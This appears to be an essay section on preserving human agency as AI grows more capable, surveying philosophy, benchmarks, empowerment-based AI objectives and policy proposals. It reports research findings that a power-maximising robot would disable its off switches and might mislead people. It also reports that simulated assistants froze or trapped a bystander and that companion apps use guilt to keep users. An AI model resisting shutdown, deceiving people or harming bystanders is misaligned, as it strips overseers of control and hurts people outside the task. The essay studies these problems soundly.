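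Most people already have almost no effect on history. A nurse in a country of 80 million still has work worth doing because her patients need her, and she would lose more if a machine nursed them better than if one replaced the country's president. Yudkowsky's remedy also doesn't answer Sparrow's objection, because an AI that was not a person could still be an agent by Pettit's standard, and people could be just as unable to resist it.

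The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the nurse's problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do practically anything and society is well governed. If people lost only their paid work, their redundancy would be shallow, because they could still spend time on hobbies, fitness and their families. It would be deep if they had no practical reason to do even these things. A pill could keep them fit without exercise, and a machine might bring up their children better than they could.

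Bostrom thinks a good deal could remain. People could enjoy themselves and have rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and take on goals to have something to strive for. Some purposes would also depend on relationships and customs. If a man has promised his dying mother that he will tend her grave himself, he cannot keep the promise by sending a robot. It is hard to say whether such purposes could fill four centuries, and they may seem inadequate to someone used to being needed. But many retired people already live largely for purposes of this kind, and plenty of them are happy.

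Bostrom assumes good government, so his book is about whether life could be worthwhile once people had solved the problem of power. Someone could agree with him that life would be worthwhile and still think, with Sparrow, that people who lived well only by a machine's permission were not free. Growing into Minds, as Yudkowsky wanted, might solve both problems, since people would have difficult things to do and could stand up to the other Minds, but they would then have the same power over everyone who had chosen to stay human.

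## Ways to preserve human agency

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI aim to increase people's own power over the long run. An AI that instead aims at people's welfare has a reason to narrow their choices, and one that merely follows instructions can make them dependent.

### An aim built on human power

Their AI system, which they call a robot, doesn't try to find out what anyone currently wants. It chooses its actions as follows:

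1. It lists goals that a person might have, such as reaching a certain place.
2. For each goal, it estimates the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes, other people's behaviour and its own plans.
3. It squares these probabilities and adds them up. The total is roughly the number of goals she can choose among, and its base-2 logarithm is her power in bits.
4. It divides 1 by each person's total and adds up the results. A smaller sum is better.
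5. It raises the sum to a power slightly above 1, so that bad moments count extra, and adds up the results over time, giving later moments less weight.
6. It usually takes the action that scores best, but not always, in case the score leaves out something important.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a total of 2, or 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, she has four possible outcomes, each of which she can reach with a probability of one half, so her total is 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits.

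The fourth step penalises inequality. If one person has two options and another has eight, the sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. If both have four, the total number of bits is the same, but the sum is 0.5, which is better. Taking away someone's last choice, by reducing her options from two to one, adds 1/2 to the sum. No gain to one other person who already has two options can make up for that, but gains to two such people can. If each of them goes from two options to five, the sum for all three people falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so the robot would accept the trade.

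Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that a stronger penalty protects people better. With a penalty of strength ξ, taking away someone's last choice cannot be justified by gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with two options. When ξ is 1, this covers gains to one other person. Protecting against gains to a million people would require a ξ of about 20, and what the robot did for everyone would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful person.

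The only experiment so far used a small simulated grid with one robot and one person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot did not know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. With only one person, the experiment could not test the inequality penalty. It also did not test dependence, because she had no way to learn to open the door herself.

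The mathematics also predicts other good behaviour. The robot would avoid offering too many options, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long menu. It would ask someone who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time to confirm a command once before obeying. But it might also mislead people about each other if false beliefs helped them achieve more.

A more serious problem is that the robot would disable some of its off switches. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help for good. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not for people who rely on it heavily. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without. The robot leaves her the pause button only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. If she would lose 20 bits without the robot instead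 of 10, the limit would be about one time in twenty, by their approximation.

Their suggested remedy for dependence, which nobody has tested, is to make the robot assume that it may break down at any step. Suppose the baker's adviser can either do everything for her or teach her as it goes. Doing everything gives her 64 options while the adviser works and 4 if it fails, while teaching gives her 32 and 8. If the adviser expects never to fail, it does everything. With ξ at 1, and leaving out the extra weight for bad moments, it should teach her once it expects to be unavailable more than about 11 per cent of the time. With ξ at 2, the threshold is about 1.5 per cent. A real service may fail less often than either threshold, so designers might have to make it overestimate its own unreliability.

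### When helping one person disempowers another

Most AI assistants serve one user at a time, and her gains may come at someone else's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares. The user and the bystander each moved towards a goal, which was replaced by a new one when they reached it, and walls and boxes could block their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment, meaning how much her actions influence what happens next, and others to infer her current goal and help her reach it. Neither kind was rewarded or penalised for its effect on the bystander.

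They counted the bystander as disempowered if he had less empowerment than he would have had with an assistant that acted at random. They used 100 random layouts for each set of abilities:

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
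| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal itself. In another, it left him trapped in a corner because freeing him did not help the user. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze him for three steps, it did so whenever he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest it treated his movements as noise. The other kind of assistant already assumed he would move at random, so it had less reason to stop him.

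These rates depend partly on the comparison with an assistant that acts at random. Such an assistant sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so one that merely ignores him counts as disempowering him. People also get in each other's way more on a 25-square grid than in most real situations. But the assistants had no hostile aim, and a stronger assistant did either less harm or much more, depending on what its designers had set it to maximise.

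One fix is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer of her goals. Someone has to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up for the bystander, and a company that sells assistants to users has little reason to give up much. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander is able to do, which is unrealistic in a busy street.

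### Developers' written rules

Companies already try to protect agency through written rules for their models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and not to encourage reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. Someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said that she wants to learn should get a different kind of help. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other sources of support.

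The constitution also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request, and to think of itself as one of the "many hands" whose cooperation such people have always needed. Refusals by AI could replace some of the protection that people would lose if governments no longer needed soldiers and officials who might disobey.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, rules out using them to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. It also discourages flattery and behaviour that could isolate users from the people around them.

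Such rules are easy to write, and outsiders can hold a company to them. But the company can rewrite them, and training may fail to instil them. What a person would endorse on reflection may depend on years of AI advice. And a model that refuses to help with a coup protects the public only if the plotters can't get another capable one that will help.

### Whether models behave this way

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from five developers on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 user messages for each behaviour. One AI model wrote the messages and another graded the replies, deducting points for specific faults.

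| Behaviour | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing information | 24.2% | 62 to 81% for four of the latest models, under 10% for twelve older ones |
| Accepts the user's unusual values | 42.1% | Meta 56%, Anthropic 25% |
| Corrects a false claim | 39.6% | xAI 51% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 60%, xAI 18% |
| Helps the user learn | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62% |
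| Keeps social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 models about 90%, Claude 4 models 12 to 24% |

The learning score is the most damning. In those tests, the user asked for guidance without the answer, but the typical reply explained everything and then gave the answer. The models didn't follow the instruction, so nobody can defend their replies as what people wanted.

Other scores depend on a disputed idea of agency. In the tests of important decisions, the user explicitly asks the model to decide for her, for example because she is under stress, and the model loses points if it does. Some people would say that deciding for her respects her choice. The tests of values use deliberately odd values, such as a strong preference for palindromes over money, so they may not show how a model treats someone's religion.

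Ratings from 468 people moderately supported the AI grader. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the grader scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to try to maximise the scores. All the models came out before Anthropic's constitution, so the results can't show whether the constitution has helped.

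*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of ten leading models. It ran 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations about learning, judgment, relationships, health and other topics. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of the tests for that. An AI judge scored the conversations, and experts agreed with it in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. The simulated users put pressure on the models, so ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often.

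Developers can also train AI systems directly to support users' agency. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that chooses among possible replies using a score that rewards support for autonomy and penalises dependency and coercion. It scored 0.07 higher than ordinary preference training, but the researchers designed both the score and the test. A better test would follow real users, as *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends, and compare their ability to understand and decide before and after months of help.

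### Trying first and practising without AI

Changes to how people use AI mainly address lost skill and careless approval. In *Autonomy by Design* (2025), the philosophers Stefan Buijsman, Sarah Carter and Juan Pablo Bermúdez divide autonomy within a field into skilled competence and the ability to form one's own values. They argue that decision-support systems threaten competence because the systems often give no reliable sign that they are failing, and threaten the ability to form values because they can shift a person's values without her noticing. They propose giving the AI a clearly limited role, adding signals that show people when to distrust it, and making time for people to reflect on how they work.

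Trials give some support to this approach. The Turkish students whose chatbot gave hints largely avoided the harm seen in those whose chatbot gave ready answers. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some people had to decide before they saw its advice, had to wait for the advice, or had to ask for it. This group followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

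If the baker spent ten minutes a week making her own decisions before seeing the adviser's advice, it would take her less than nine hours a year, and she could still follow the advice. If she instead practised without any AI, making 100 of her thousand choices alone at her original skill, she would get about 20 more of them wrong than the adviser would. She could limit the damage by practising on small purchases, though that might not prepare her for a loan contract.

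Nobody knows how much practice people need to keep their skills. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded after early gains in productivity. The Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their unaided detection rate fell. If that fall was real, ordinary work without the software did not protect their skills, and they may need practice with feedback, as pilots get in simulators.

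Limits on companion products address emotional dependence. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to show reminders to users they know are minors. At least every three hours, the reminders must tell these users to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. A minor who talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes every night would never see one, and there is little evidence on whether the reminders help. A ban on manipulative design might do more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that they would miss something by leaving.

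Sudden limits on an AI companion can also hurt people who already depend on it. When the maker of the companion app Replika removed erotic conversation in early 2023, some users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight.

### Decisions and skills that people keep

A law can reserve certain decisions for people, such as prison sentences or the use of nuclear weapons. By itself, such a law protects only formal authority, which the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands also had. The European Union's data protection law restricts important decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This approach is promising because the court looked at how the decision was really made. A regulator could go further and require enough staff, time and independent information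 for people to reject a bad recommendation. This would make decisions slower and more expensive, and sometimes worse.

A skill reserve is a group of people who stay able to do work that machines normally do. It addresses dependence and keeps open the chance of taking back control later. The United States Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

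Suppose a country wants 500 engineers who can run the power grid without AI, and each trains for fifteen years and then serves for thirty. It would need about 17 new trainees a year and would be paying about 750 people at any time, including 250 in training. That is a small price for insurance against a national blackout. But the engineers would have to run parts of the real grid regularly, and after twenty years without a failure, the scheme would be easy to cut from the budget.

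### Taxes and ownership

Taxes on AI address the loss of income and public revenue that could follow if machines replaced workers. Irwin and colleagues take from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood a formula for the most that taxes on work can raise as a share of national output:

maximum share = L / (1 + εL)

Here L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxed work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1 and labour's share falls from 60 to 5 per cent, the maximum falls from 37.5 to about 4.8 per cent of output.

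One proposal is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would pay 10 cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count from outside the system. If that check failed, a standard rate for that type of model would apply, with direct inspection of the system as a last resort. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

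The proposal exempts AI that businesses use to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax, so the tax would raise money without slowing the loss of jobs. People who run models on their own computers might also avoid the tax. Public payments from AI revenue would still leave citizens dependent on the government, much as oil income can.

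Broad ownership of capital would give people an income that relies less on the government's goodwill, but how much less depends on how they hold the capital. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil money since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, which the governor cut by about half in 2016. Personally owned shares would be harder to take away, but people can sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a few people ended up owning much of the economy.

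### Measuring people's influence

If a society measured how much influence people have, it could respond sooner when they lose it. For culture, Sahoo proposes an index with four parts: the share of popular works made by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, how much people interact with each other instead of with AI, and how varied AI-made culture is. Citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minorities, would set the index's weights and write binding rules for AI products. They would meet in eighteen-month cycles. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release.

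Nobody has tried the index, and people could game it by putting a human name on a machine's work. A review would be triggered if any part of the index fell by more than a set number of points within twelve months. If the limit were 5 points, the human share of popular works could fall by 4 points a year, from 80 to 40 per cent in a decade, without triggering a review. The index is most needed to detect gradual losses like this, so it should also have a fixed floor or a comparison with the level ten years earlier.

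### Losing to competitors

All these proposals face the objection that people who adopt them will lose to people who don't. The baker may prefer an adviser that answers immediately, and a firm that reviews every decision will be slower than its rivals. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If a team works faster when its human member defers completely to the AI, it may win the work even though the results no longer reflect that person's values.

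The evidence that users will demand products that protect their agency is poor. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them, which Sharma and colleagues say could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Claude's score for maintaining social boundaries fell sharply between versions, and Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that developers have incentives not to keep that behaviour. Demand is more likely to help where the buyer is not the user. A school that pays for a tutoring system wants its pupils to pass exams without it, and a hospital may want surgeons who can finish an operation when the software fails.

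Law is a stronger response because it can apply the same requirement to every competitor. American airlines must give their pilots regular simulator training that includes manual flying, so none of them can undercut the others by skipping it. A similar rule could require AI companies to offer a mode that asks for the user's answer before giving its own.

National law works less well when the competitors are abroad. A token tax partly solves this, since foreign and domestic suppliers pay the same rate on what they sell in the country. But countries with large AI companies may object. In 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large technology companies' digital services after the United States broke off trade talks over it. Sahoo proposes that countries recognise each other's standards, so that a product meeting them could be sold in a large common market. That gives companies a reason to comply, though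 it offers little to a country that fears losing a military or scientific race.

Rivals can agree to limits when neither expects to lose by them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise to keep people in charge of research or factories would require much greater sacrifices and be harder to verify.

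Laws and treaties also depend on governments that still have reasons to listen to their citizens. Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to do so. A government that waited until AI companies provided most of its revenue would have to impose the tax on the companies it could least afford to lose.
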